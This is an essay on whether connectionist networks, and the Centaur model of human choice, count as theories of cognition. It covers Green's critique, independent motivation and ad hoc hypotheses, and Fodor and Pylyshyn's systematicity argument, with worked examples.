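Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for beliefs inside a network and could not find them. The psychologist Christopher Green raised a more basic question: what does any part of a network stand for in a person's mind or brain? Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, argued that without an answer a network can reproduce human performance and still not be a theory of it. His argument has five steps:

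1. In a good theory, each unobservable entity has a specific job, and there is evidence for that entity in particular.
2. If a network is a theory of some mental ability, then its units, connections and rules are the theory's unobservable entities.
3. In a distributed network, the units and connections correspond to nothing known about that ability, and none of them has a specific job.
4. Many of them are therefore optional, since the network would do about as well with somewhat more or fewer.
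5. So the network's success does not confirm them, and it teaches us little about the ability.

Green regards whether thought is symbolic as a separate question, so he is not defending symbolic programs here. He suspects that networks often succeed where symbolic programs fail partly because modellers allow themselves a huge number of adjustable parts and never have to say what any of them is.

### Genes, memory stores and unit 123

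Green uses Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance as a model of a good theory. Mendel could not observe genes, but by assuming they existed he could predict how often a trait would appear in later generations. Suppose a pea plant carries two copies of a gene for flower colour, and the purple version A masks the white version a. A cross between two Aa plants produces AA, Aa, aA and aa equally often, so one in four of the offspring has white flowers. The white version has no visible effect in the parents, but the prediction depends on it.

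His example from psychology is Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's model of memory. New information enters a short-term store, which holds only a few items, and only while the person rehearses them. Rehearsal also moves some items into a long-term store, which has practically no limit. Nobody can see either store, but each has its own function, and psychologists designed experiments to block one and study the other in isolation. Later theorists divided both stores further, and researchers ran thousands of experiments to show that the new parts work independently.

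Symbolic programs meet the same standard. Robert Berwick's model of grammar contains a rule called ATTACH-NOUN because without it nouns would not be attached to noun phrases and the output would be ungrammatical. Green thinks that "unit 123" in a distributed network probably has no particular justification, and that the network would probably work just as well without it. He also asks whether a successful network with 326 units confirms that exactly 326 units govern the ability. That conclusion would be absurd, since 325 or 350 might have worked as well, and nobody knows what they are units of.

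Networks with different numbers of units can behave identically, as the five-unit network described earlier shows. C can be replaced with two copies, each with C's incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.3 but an outgoing weight of 0.75, half of C's. When only A is on, the copies together supply (0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.75, the same as C alone, and they match C for every other input too. Both hidden units can also be removed if A and B are connected directly to E with weights of 1.07 and 0.61. The network therefore behaves the same with three hidden units, two or none. Splitting a unit works in any network, but removing the hidden units works here only because they do nothing but add.

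A trained network may still depend on a particular unit. If D is removed and the other weights stay the same, E no longer turns on for A alone. Similarly, the network that contains unit 123 may need it, even though a different network does equally well without any such unit. Green's argument requires only that such an alternative exists, because the modeller wants to learn about people and has no reason to prefer one of these networks to the other.

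A modeller could retreat to the claim that the theory concerns only the general architecture and the learning rule. Green finds this claim too weak to be of much value. He draws on Karl Popper's view that scientists should make bold claims that a test could refute. A successful test is worth less when the modeller has protected more of the details from refutation.

However, requiring independent evidence for every entity is too strict, even for genes. In 1918 Ronald Fisher explained the resemblance between relatives in traits such as height by supposing that many genes each add a little. He did not know how many there were and had no evidence for any particular one. But breeding experiments had already shown that genes exist, and his theory made predictions about how closely brothers or cousins should resemble each other. A theory therefore needs independent evidence for a kind of entity,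 but not for every member of that kind. Units in a network can't meet even this weaker requirement until somebody says what kind of thing they are.

### T-representation and s-representation

In 2001 Green sharpened this point by separating two senses of "representation". A part of a theory t-represents ("t" for "theoretical") the thing it stands for, as a white circle in a diagram of an atom may stand for a proton. The proton is not about anything, but a belief is about something, and Green calls this second relation s-representation ("s" for "semantic"). A symbol in a theory of Henry's mind may t-represent his belief about his car keys, and the belief s-represents the keys. The symbol itself is not about the keys, just as the circle has no electric charge.

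Green complains that Smolensky discusses what units mean without having established what they t-represent. For example, one unit in the past-tense network stands for "roundedness preceded by frontalness". If something in a speaker's head corresponds to this unit, one can ask whether it has that meaning, but otherwise there is nothing in the speaker to have it.

Green is right that when someone offers a network as a model of people, we should find the human counterpart of each unit before asking what information it carries. But one can also study a network for its own sake. A language model that translates letters is not a theory of people, so researchers can ask what information its activity carries without first finding those counterparts. Green comments on this case only in a footnote. He allows that the parts of a model would themselves s-represent if the model really had cognition, but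 dismisses the idea by asking whether it would then be a crime to turn off the network on one's desktop. This dismissal is too quick, because a pattern of activity can carry the information that a verb is in the past tense, and later layers can use it, whether or not the network thinks or has any moral standing.

### Claims about networks as the theory

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, denies that units and connections are the unobservable entities of the theory. He points out that scientists put forward theories in articles, where they say which general properties of a network explain its behaviour. The network is a tool for developing and testing such claims.

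One of his examples is the network for reading words aloud that Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published in 1989. The traditional account had two processes, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and invented words, and that readers have no explicit entry for each word. These claims are not about the number of units, but they are bold by Popper's standard because the traditional account contradicts them.

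Goldsmith also rejected Green's picture of a modeller who has a working network but no idea how it works. Researchers already had several techniques for analysing hidden units, and he saw no limit in principle to what they could find out, though he admitted that much more remained to be done.

This answers the question about 326 units well, but it leaves open what a network's success shows about the modeller's claim. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart discusses two traditional benefits of a successful simulation, which concern whether a theory is sufficient and whether it is complete. To the extent that Seidenberg and McClelland's network reads as people do, it is evidence that their theory is sufficient. It does not show that people read with a single process, because a network with two might read equally well. To support that claim, a modeller has to show that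 networks without the proposed property go wrong in ways that people do not. Some modellers have moved in this direction. David Plaut and Tim Shallice, for example, varied the design of a network that imitates a reading disorder to see which properties its errors depended on.

### Networks with a unit for every word

In *Localist Connectionism Fits the Bill*, Grainger and Jacobs (1998) accept Green's criticism of distributed networks but point out that it does not apply to localist ones. In McClelland and Rumelhart's (1981) interactive activation model, the unit for the word "work" is as easy to justify as ATTACH-NOUN, since the model would not recognise "work" without that unit.

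Grainger and Jacobs add that localist models are more precise than verbal theories such as the two-store theory of memory, which they consider a starting point at best. Modellers can also build two localist models that differ in a single feature, such as whether word units send activity back to letter units, and compare both with experimental results. Grainger and Jacobs concede that any model becomes less transparent as it grows.

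The complaint that units have no specific job doesn't apply to localist models. But the modeller often assigns these jobs by hand, and labelling a unit is not evidence that readers have anything corresponding to it. Seidenberg and McClelland's network can also read, without a unit for any word. So the unit for "work" is a clear hypothesis about readers that still needs support. Pointing to localist models also doesn't answer the complaint about the distributed networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind, which Grainger and Jacobs don't try to defend.

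### Atoms, lasers and rats

Defenders of distributed networks can point out that early atomic theory also posited enormous numbers of entities about which almost nothing was known. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that a new research programme needs a period of grace, and perhaps networks deserve one too. Green admits that he has no conclusive answer but gives the comparison with atoms little weight. Atoms are ordinary material objects, he says, and someone who could look closely enough at a table would eventually see them. Unless units are neurons, he sees no obvious way to get from behaviour and thought down to them.

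This answer relies on hindsight, since nobody in the nineteenth century could look that closely, and respectable scientists doubted that atoms existed. Most of the remaining doubters accepted atoms after Jean Perrin showed, around 1910, that about a dozen different methods gave roughly the same figure for the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance. That suggests a better reply to the defenders of networks. Independent methods agreed on the number of molecules, but the modeller chooses the number of hidden units and can change it by splitting units without affecting the network's behaviour.

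Opie, one of Green's commentators, defended networks as idealisations. He argued, following the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, that physicists use frictionless surfaces, perfectly spherical planets and even outright fictions in models otherwise meant to describe reality. Green replied by examining Cartwright's account. In one of her examples, a diagram of a laser contains a box labelled "damping", which makes the equations come out right but does not describe how the laser's housing damps the light. Green accepts such devices if some other parts of the model describe real features of the laser. He would also accept a network with fictional parts if somebody said which parts are not fictional.

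Michael McCloskey proposed that psychologists could use networks as they use laboratory animals. They could damage a network however they like, knowing its structure exactly, and then generalise the results to people. Green answers that psychologists generalise from rats because rats and people share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, while networks and people share nothing comparable.

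He also says that experiments on networks are not really empirical, because a program's output follows mathematically from the program. This is true of the output, but whether a network makes the same mistakes as people is still an empirical question, because nobody can deduce people's mistakes from the program.

### The historian's network

Green's best-known illustration is a historian who wants to understand revolutions. He describes many past uprisings using variables such as the state of the economy, the population's morale and popular political ideas, which become the inputs to a network. The output units stand for results such as a revolution, a political concession or suppression by force. He puts 72 hidden units between the inputs and outputs, and calls them "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". After training, the network gives the right answer in case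 after case. Given the conditions in France just before 1789, for example, it predicts that the government will fall.

Green concludes that the historian has not learned very much about revolutions. The network's 72 hidden units certainly do not show that a revolution involves 72 of anything. If the units stood for parties or political leaders, the network would embody a theory of revolution that other historians could dispute, but as it is, the network only computes the right results.

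The network may not be able to do even that for uprisings it has not seen. If it has ten inputs and four outputs, its 72 hidden units give it (10 × 72) + (72 × 4) = 1,008 weights, not counting biases. With a few hundred uprisings to learn from, it could memorise the answers, which is an example of Green's worry about adjustable parts.

But suppose the historian held back a fifth of the uprisings from training, and the network predicted those correctly too. He would learn that his variables contain enough information to predict how an uprising ends, which some historians would deny. He could also find out which variables matter by leaving them out one at a time and retraining. These would be discoveries about revolutions, and Green's conclusion is too harsh because it overlooks them. But the historian still would not learn from them how a bad harvest leads to the fall of a government.

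### Centaur, a network for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that they trained further on the results of psychological experiments to predict human choices. They present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which they argue must cover every domain, whereas most existing models cover only one.

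Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning, planning and other topics. The researchers turned each experiment into text containing the instructions and then what the person saw and did on every trial. For example, a person presses C on a slot machine task and loses eight points, then presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and wins one point. During training, the model had to predict only the person's responses.

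Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. Binz and colleagues left these weights unchanged and added a small number of new ones to each layer. For example, if a layer has a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, one can train a table of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, then add their product to the original table. This requires training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Centaur has about 100 million new weights, equal to 0.15% of Llama's. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

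For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and used it to predict the choices of the other 10%. The score for each choice is

−ln(probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made)

and the researchers averaged this over all choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options gives ln 2, or about 0.69. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

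| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models, which scored 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The new story replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets. Psych-101 contained tasks similar to the three-option choice, some with two options and some with more than three, but none with exactly three.

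On logical reasoning, further training improved on Llama but may not have produced useful predictions. The items came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions normally have five answer choices. If the experiment kept that format, assigning equal probability to each choice would have scored ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices as input instead of a person's, which they call a much stronger test. In a task that involves exploring two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another task, some of its runs relied only on past rewards, some planned ahead, and others mixed the two, as people's choices do. In economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves 64% of the time and an artificial player's 35% of the time. People in the original study were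 also worse at predicting the artificial player.

Centaur is therefore in a much better position than the historian's network with new cases, but its internals are no easier to interpret. Binz and colleagues report that its internal activity matched human brain activity more closely after the additional training, but we cannot infer from this what any one of the 100 million new weights stands for.

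### Prediction without a theory

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models but dispute Centaur's contribution to theory. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes this objection further. It calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it does not explain the mechanisms of cognition, and concludes that Centaur, as it stands, cannot lead to a unified theory.

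O'Grady (2025) reports evidence that supports the critics. Centaur can recall far more digits than any person and respond with superhuman reaction times, even though Psych-101 includes experiments on both. In Atkinson and Shiffrin's theory, people forget long lists because the short-term store holds only a few items. Centaur has no such store, and a language model can consult all of the text it is given. It can learn to predict where people's memory fails without having a memory that fails in the same way.

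The main test may also be easier than it seems, because Centaur sees a person's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. Suppose that someone who plays two slot machines repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives repetition a probability of 0.8, and ignores wins and losses altogether, would score

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

which is much better than guessing. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a suspicion of this general kind. The experiments that Centaur carried out by itself offer some protection, since there were no human choices for it to copy, but Binz and colleagues report only three tasks of that sort, and digit recall is not one of them.

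Bowers and his colleagues had already made a more general complaint in 2023. As *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts, they found remarkably weak evidence that networks that recognise objects as well as people do also recognise them in the way people do, and they asked for severe tests. A severe test of a claim is one the claim would probably fail if it were false. By this standard, the magic carpets were a fairly severe test of the claim that Centaur can predict choices in a task with a new story, but not of the claim that it chooses in the way people do, since a very different mechanism could have passed.

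*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the problem to an undefended assumption of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. If researchers compare only outputs, a system that thinks and one that doesn't can receive the same score. The paper is right to criticize this comparison, but functionalism is not really to blame. Most functionalists care about both the final response and how inner states affect one another, so they too would want to know what happens inside Centaur.

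Binz and colleagues partly answer this in the paper that introduced Centaur, where they describe a predictive model as a first step towards a theory, not the theory itself. They also present a case study to show how Centaur could guide the development of theories. A psychologist could, for example, compare a simple, interpretable theory with Centaur and look for choices that only Centaur predicts. Those choices must follow some regularity that the theory leaves out. Choices that neither predicts may just be random. The historian could use his network in the same way to find gaps in ordinary explanations of revolution.

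Centaur could also be useful without contributing to theory. Musslick (2025) compares a simulated participant to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins from their sequences and has sped up research in chemistry. A reliable simulator would let psychologists try out experiments before recruiting anyone. They could do this without knowing what unit 123 stands for, though a simulator that recalls too many digits could seriously mislead them.

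When the paper appeared, Marcel Binz said that the research community still needed to validate Centaur. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, reports that the team planned to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people, because most participants so far had been educated Westerners in industrialised countries. Binz expected every later version to be better. More data may well correct some of Centaur's inhuman performances, but the objection from Bowers and his colleagues would stand even if every prediction were right.

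*Not Even Wrong* overstates its case, though, when it treats a unified theory as unattainable by definition. Centaur has mechanisms, but we lack a description of them in psychological terms. Researchers might find one by studying its internal activity, as analysis of NETtalk revealed patterns for vowels and consonants. That would give them a hypothesis about how people choose, but they would still need a reason besides Centaur's accuracy to think it is true.

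## What it means for a mechanism to be independently motivated

Centaur's critics wanted a reason, besides accurate predictions, to believe in the mechanisms inside a model. Seidenberg, who defended networks and helped build the reading model described earlier, accepted a similar demand in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). Goldsmith explains that Seidenberg borrowed Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. Psychologists build a descriptive theory around experimental results. It can organise those results and even yield new predictions. An explanatory theory relies on a few concepts that are "independently motivated rather than task- or phenomenon-specific".

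Suppose people take longer to read aloud irregular words such as "pint" than regular ones such as "mint". A psychologist could make a model of reading fit this data by adding an "irregularity delay", a component that slows the reading of every irregular word by 30 milliseconds. The model would also correctly predict that people are slow to read "yacht", which was not in the experiment. But the only reason to believe in this component is the slowness it was added to explain.

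### Independent motivation and ad hoc assumptions

A mechanism introduced to explain a phenomenon is independently motivated if we have some reason to believe in it apart from that phenomenon, and ad hoc if we do not. The reason may be evidence from a different phenomenon, or that the mechanism follows from principles the theory needs anyway. Phillips and Wilson (2010), in *Categorial Compositionality*, similarly describe an ad hoc assumption as one that is unconnected to the core of the theory, serves only to fit the data, and cannot be confirmed independently of the theory.

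An assumption can stop being ad hoc when new evidence supports it. Ancient astronomers supposed that planets move in small circles around points that are themselves moving. Phillips and Wilson suggest that the moons of Jupiter, which circle a moving planet, would have given those astronomers independent evidence for this kind of motion.

Philosophers disagree about exactly what makes a hypothesis ad hoc. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, criticises the view that ad hoc hypotheses are those without independent empirical support, and argues for a definition based on coherence. *The magic of ad hoc solutions* counts a solution as ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it does not diagnose the problem. A famous case shows that a proposal can be ad hoc under one definition but not another. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion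 through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. No other observation supported this at the time, but Lorentz argued that the shrinking would follow if the forces that hold matter together behaved like electric forces. The proposal therefore had some backing from theory but none from independent evidence. This report counts both kinds of support as independent motivation but gives evidence more weight, because theoretical backing can rest on a guess, as Lorentz's did.

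Independent motivation is easy to confuse with predictive success, but a successful prediction provides it only if the prediction concerns something other than the phenomenon the mechanism was introduced to explain. The prediction about "yacht" concerns that same phenomenon, so it doesn't independently motivate the irregularity delay. If people showed the same delay when producing irregular past tenses such as "went", that would be a reason to believe in the delay that didn't depend on reading.

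Being independently motivated is also different from having few free parameters, the numbers that a modeller can adjust to fit the data. The irregularity delay has only one free parameter and is still ad hoc. Fisher's genes were independently motivated even though he left their number open.

Independent motivation is also different from resemblance to the brain. Goldsmith says that "brain style" computation would be worth pursuing for its theoretical advantages even if a computer scientist had invented it and named it the "Von Brain machine". Facts about the brain can supply an independent reason for a mechanism, but so can facts about behaviour. Building the irregularity delay out of realistic neurons gives a modeller no reason to think that readers have one.

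Seidenberg's phrase also conflates two properties, since a mechanism can be specific to one task and still be independently motivated. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour matching by supposing that the eye has three kinds of receptor. In the 1960s, physiologists measured which wavelengths single cells in the retina absorb and found three kinds of cell. These cells serve little besides vision in good light, but they are not ad hoc, because the evidence for them no longer depends on colour matching.

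### Why Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun

Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun in the sky. Venus is never more than about 47 degrees away, and Mercury never more than about 28. Ptolemy, who placed the Earth at the centre, had each planet move around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of the epicycle moved around the Earth on a much larger circle. Seen from the Earth, Venus is furthest from the centre of its epicycle when the line of sight just touches the epicycle, and then

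sin(angle) = radius of epicycle ÷ distance from the Earth to its centre

Ptolemy's ratio for Venus was about 0.72, which gives an angle of 46 degrees between Venus and the centre of the epicycle. To get the angle between Venus and the Sun, he also had to stipulate that the centre always lies in roughly the same direction as the Sun and so goes around the Earth in exactly a year. Nothing else in his theory requires this. If the centre took eleven months, Venus would sometimes be opposite the Sun and high in the sky at midnight.

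Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, with the orbits of Mercury and Venus inside the Earth's. The same formula applies, now using the radius of Venus's orbit divided by the radius of the Earth's. The ratio is again about 0.72 and the angle again 46 degrees, so the theories do equally well on this point. Copernicus did not predict the number either, since astronomers work out the size of the orbit from the observed angle. But his arrangement implies, without a further assumption, that the angle must have a limit below 90 degrees, because someone standing outside a circle never has to turn as far as 90 degrees from its centre to see any part of it.

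Ptolemy's stipulation reduces the number of free parameters by fixing a speed that he could otherwise have chosen, but it is still ad hoc because its only purpose is to keep the two planets near the Sun. Copernicus's arrangement of the orbits also explains why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, which happens when the Earth and another planet pass each other. *Parameter Determination* describes the key parameters of Copernicus's system as fixed and linked in a way that impressed even astronomers who rejected the system.

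Those who rejected Copernicus's system could adopt Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun moves around a stationary Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Mercury and Venus then stay near the Sun for the same reason as in Copernicus's system. A reason for one part of a theory doesn't automatically extend to the rest, and here the behaviour of Mercury and Venus supports only the claim that they circle the Sun, which both systems share. It doesn't show that the Earth moves.

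### John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn hold networks to a similar standard. They begin with systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. They may know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so systematicity concerns how people combine words, not how many they know.

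Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that inference and animal thought are systematic too. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." Fodor and Pylyshyn would bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

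A person would not be able to think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John, and these two thoughts are related in meaning. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, separates these two facts. One can imagine a mind that could think that John loves Mary if and only if it could think that the cat is on the mat, even though those thoughts are unrelated in meaning. A good theory should explain why human minds are not like that.

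Some critics deny that thought is systematic in general, and language does have exceptions. Someone who understands "kicked", "the" and "bucket" may not understand the idiom "kicked the bucket". Fodor answered that even a little systematicity would be enough for his argument. This seems fair, because a theory on which related thoughts are unconnected gives no reason to expect even a partial pattern.

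Classical theories, which describe thinking as operations on structured symbols, seem to explain the pattern easily. If a mind has symbols for John, Mary and loving and a way to combine them, it can think both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and if it loses the symbol for John, it loses both thoughts. But a mind with a separate, unstructured symbol for each whole thought could lose the first and keep the second.

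Fodor and Pylyshyn place networks in the second group. They grant that a modeller could make it a policy to include "Mary loves John" in every network that includes "John loves Mary", but they say it's "not enough just to stipulate systematicity" and ask for a mechanism that enforces it. The policy has the same fault as Ptolemy's stipulation about the Sun.

Phillips (2007) illustrates this in a review entitled *Kenneth Aizawa, The Systematicity Arguments, Studies in Brain and Mind*. If you asked dozens of people how much money they were carrying, and every amount was a multiple of five cents, you would infer that the smallest coin is worth five cents. The answers would also fit one-cent coins that people happen to carry in fives, but then you would need to explain why people carry them that way.

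### Does it matter what implements a mind?

*Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma that the argument creates for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they do not provide an adequate theory of how the mind is organised, but if they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, they do not provide an alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn favour treating networks as accounts of implementation. On this view, a connectionist describes the machinery that runs the mind's symbolic program, much as an engineer describes a computer's circuits.

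Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are accounts of implementation but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology, because facts about what implements the mind can rule out claims about how it thinks. One of their examples is a procedure for addition that subtracts 1 from the second number and adds 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. It always gives the right answer, but it needs a million steps to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, a sum most people can do in less than a second. Neurons are so slow that, on one well-known estimate, the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row in that period. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, people cannot be using this procedure.

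In another of their examples, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably consider it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network with distributed representations, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns of activity, so a change to the weights that affects one pattern also affects the other, without a programmer having to write a rule about apes. Similarity between patterns also explains why a damaged network often produces a related item instead of nonsense.

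Chater and Oaksford are right that "mere implementation" is a poor reason to ignore networks. Their examples also give distributed patterns some independent motivation, since the same property accounts for both guesses about apes and the effects of damage. But neither example explains systematicity. Similar patterns make a network likely to treat similar things alike, whereas someone who thinks that John loves Mary has to keep that thought distinct from the very similar thought that Mary loves John.

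### A tensor product for "John loves Mary"

Smolensky's tensor products keep such thoughts apart without giving each one its own unit. The method combines each word with its role in the sentence and adds up the results. Here are some simple vectors for the words and the roles:

| Word | Vector | Role | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 0) | lover | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| loves | (1, 1) | relation | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
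| Mary | (0, 1) | loved | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

To bind a word to a role, multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector. This operation is called an outer product. It gives two rows of four numbers, which eight units can hold as their activations. Then add the three results:

| Binding | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
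| loves as relation | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Mary as loved | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

To find out who the lover is, multiply each row of the sum by the vector for "lover", add up the four products, and divide by 4, which is what that vector gives when multiplied by itself:

- first row: (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1
- second row: (2 + 0 + 0 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0

The answer is (1, 0), which is John. The vector for "loved" gives (2 − 2 + 0 − 0) ÷ 4 = 0 and (2 − 0 + 0 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1, which is Mary. This works because the role vectors are at right angles to one another, so each cancels what the others contributed. For "Mary loves John" the rows are 2, 0, 0, −2 and 2, 2, 0, 0, and the same calculation makes Mary the lover. Adding the word vectors without binding them to roles would give (2, 2) for both sentences.

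Each of the eight units receives contributions from two words, so no unit stands for John. Phillips and Wilson point out that this differs from a classical expression, which literally contains the symbols for its parts. So it is not obvious that a network with tensor products merely implements a classical system. But if the network can bind any word to any role, it can represent Mary as the lover whenever it can represent John as the lover and Mary as the one he loves.

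In a passage that Aizawa quotes from their 1990 reply to Smolensky, Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin admitted that one can wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John". But one could just as well wire it to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents some thought about other people and another relation. This is true of networks in general. For example, a network might have one unit for John as lover and one for Mary as loved, but no way to represent Mary as lover. Networks can therefore use the tensor product but do not have to.

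The mechanism could still be independently motivated if people needed the same operation for something else, such as vision. A visual system that only added up the colours and shapes in a scene could not tell a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square, but binding each colour to its shape would let it distinguish them.

People's mistakes could also provide evidence for the mechanism. If the vectors for "lover" and "loved" overlapped by a fifth, the answer to "who is the lover?" would be John plus a fifth of Mary, or (1, 0.2). So if people use tensor products, they should confuse who did what more often when the roles are similar. Evidence of this pattern would support the mechanism independently of systematicity. The construction alone shows only that a distributed network can be systematic.

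### The classical theory's own stipulation

The classical theory turns out to have a similar problem. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, argues that classical and connectionist theories both rely on arbitrary hypotheses, and *The Systematicity of Cognitive Representations*, another chapter of the same book, reaches the same verdict about the thoughts themselves. Phillips's review gives a set of rules that produces a systematic group of sentences:

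- a sentence consists of a subject, "loves" and an object
- the subject is "John" or "Mary"
- the object is "John" or "Mary"

These rules yield all four combinations. But consider another set:

- a sentence consists of "John loves" and an object, or else it is "Mary loves Mary"
- the object is "John" or "Mary"

The second set yields "John loves John", "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves Mary", but never "Mary loves John". It is just as classical as the first, since it also builds sentences out of parts by rules. Phillips and Wilson use a grammar like this to show that structured symbols are not enough. A classical theorist has to add that minds contain grammars like the first and not the second.

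Inference raises a related difficulty. A mind could store its thoughts with the relation first, as in "loves John Mary", but reason by a process that expects the relation last. Its symbols would have structure and its processes would respond to structure, but the two would not match. Phillips and Wilson (2011), in *Categorial Compositionality II*, say that the classical theory rules this out only by an ad hoc convention.

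A defender could reply that the second grammar is needlessly complicated. With a hundred names, the first grammar would only need longer lists, while a grammar with many gaps would need many special rules. Aizawa shows that a preference for simplicity is part of the background to Fodor's argument, since Chomsky rejected some grammars of English as too complex and ad hoc even if they could produce the right sentences. But a linguist's preference for simple grammars does not explain why brains have them. Perhaps children favour simple grammars when they learn, but then learning would provide much of the explanation, and a connectionist could appeal to it too.

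In *Explaining Systematicity*, Hadley (1997) objected that many accepted scientific explanations would fail Aizawa's standard, and argued that both theories explain systematicity because both make it necessary once suitable assumptions are added. Aizawa answered that this is not enough. The astronomical example supports him, because Ptolemy's theory, with its stipulation added, also makes it necessary that Venus stays near the Sun.

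But Hadley is right that a theory can't be expected to explain everything without added assumptions. Newton's laws do not imply that the planets all go around the Sun in the same direction. Astronomers explain the shared direction by adding that the planets formed from a single rotating disc, and telescopes show such discs around young stars. The added assumption is acceptable because there is independent evidence for it. By this standard, Aizawa's argument shows that neither side had supported its added assumption, but leaves open whether either could.

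Phillips and Wilson hope to avoid any added assumptions. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, to define a construction that allows exactly one collection of abilities, the systematic one. This makes their explanation more precise, but they still need a reason to think that minds contain that construction rather than another. In his review, Phillips himself wonders whether a standard drawn from the history of astronomy suits cognitive science.

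### Training a network to be systematic

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that the only mechanism known to produce pervasive systematicity was a classical one. In 2010, Phillips and Wilson added that widely used learning networks had still failed to become systematic. Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met the challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published in *Nature*. They used a standard type of network but trained it by meta-learning, giving it many small learning problems so that it got better at learning new things.

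In each problem, the network received a few instructions in made-up words and the correct responses, which were rows of coloured circles. It then had to respond to new combinations of those words. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means doing something three times, then "dax fep" means three red circles. The meanings changed between problems, so the network could not rely on memorising them. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* gives the everyday example of someone who knows "twice", has just learned the verb "to tiktok", and immediately understands "to tiktok twice".

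People who took the same kind of test gave the response that the rules require about four times in five, and the network did so about as often. Of the seven models Lake and Baroni compared, only the network trained by meta-learning was both systematic and flexible. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match people, and the ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Devitt reported that the meta-learning network also did better than ChatGPT and GPT-4, though that comparison is now only of historical interest.

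The human-like mistakes are weaker evidence than the correct answers, because the researchers included typical human mistakes in part of the training. The network also failed some tests that required longer responses than any it had practised. It therefore seems to have been systematic for the kinds of combination its training covered, but not for every combination of familiar parts.

Still, the result meets one part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They asked for something beyond the bare architecture to make networks systematic, and training can do this. A good explanation of why this particular network is systematic is that training rewarded systematic responses and changed the weights until the network gave them.

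Lake and Baroni's training is a much less complete answer to why people are systematic. They chose the practice problems because they teach this skill, so as an explanation of people the training is ad hoc until there is evidence that people undergo something similar. Such evidence may exist, since children constantly meet new words and have to combine them with old ones. Researchers could test whether children who have had less of this practice are less systematic. If all children were equally systematic however little practice they had, the explanation would be wrong.

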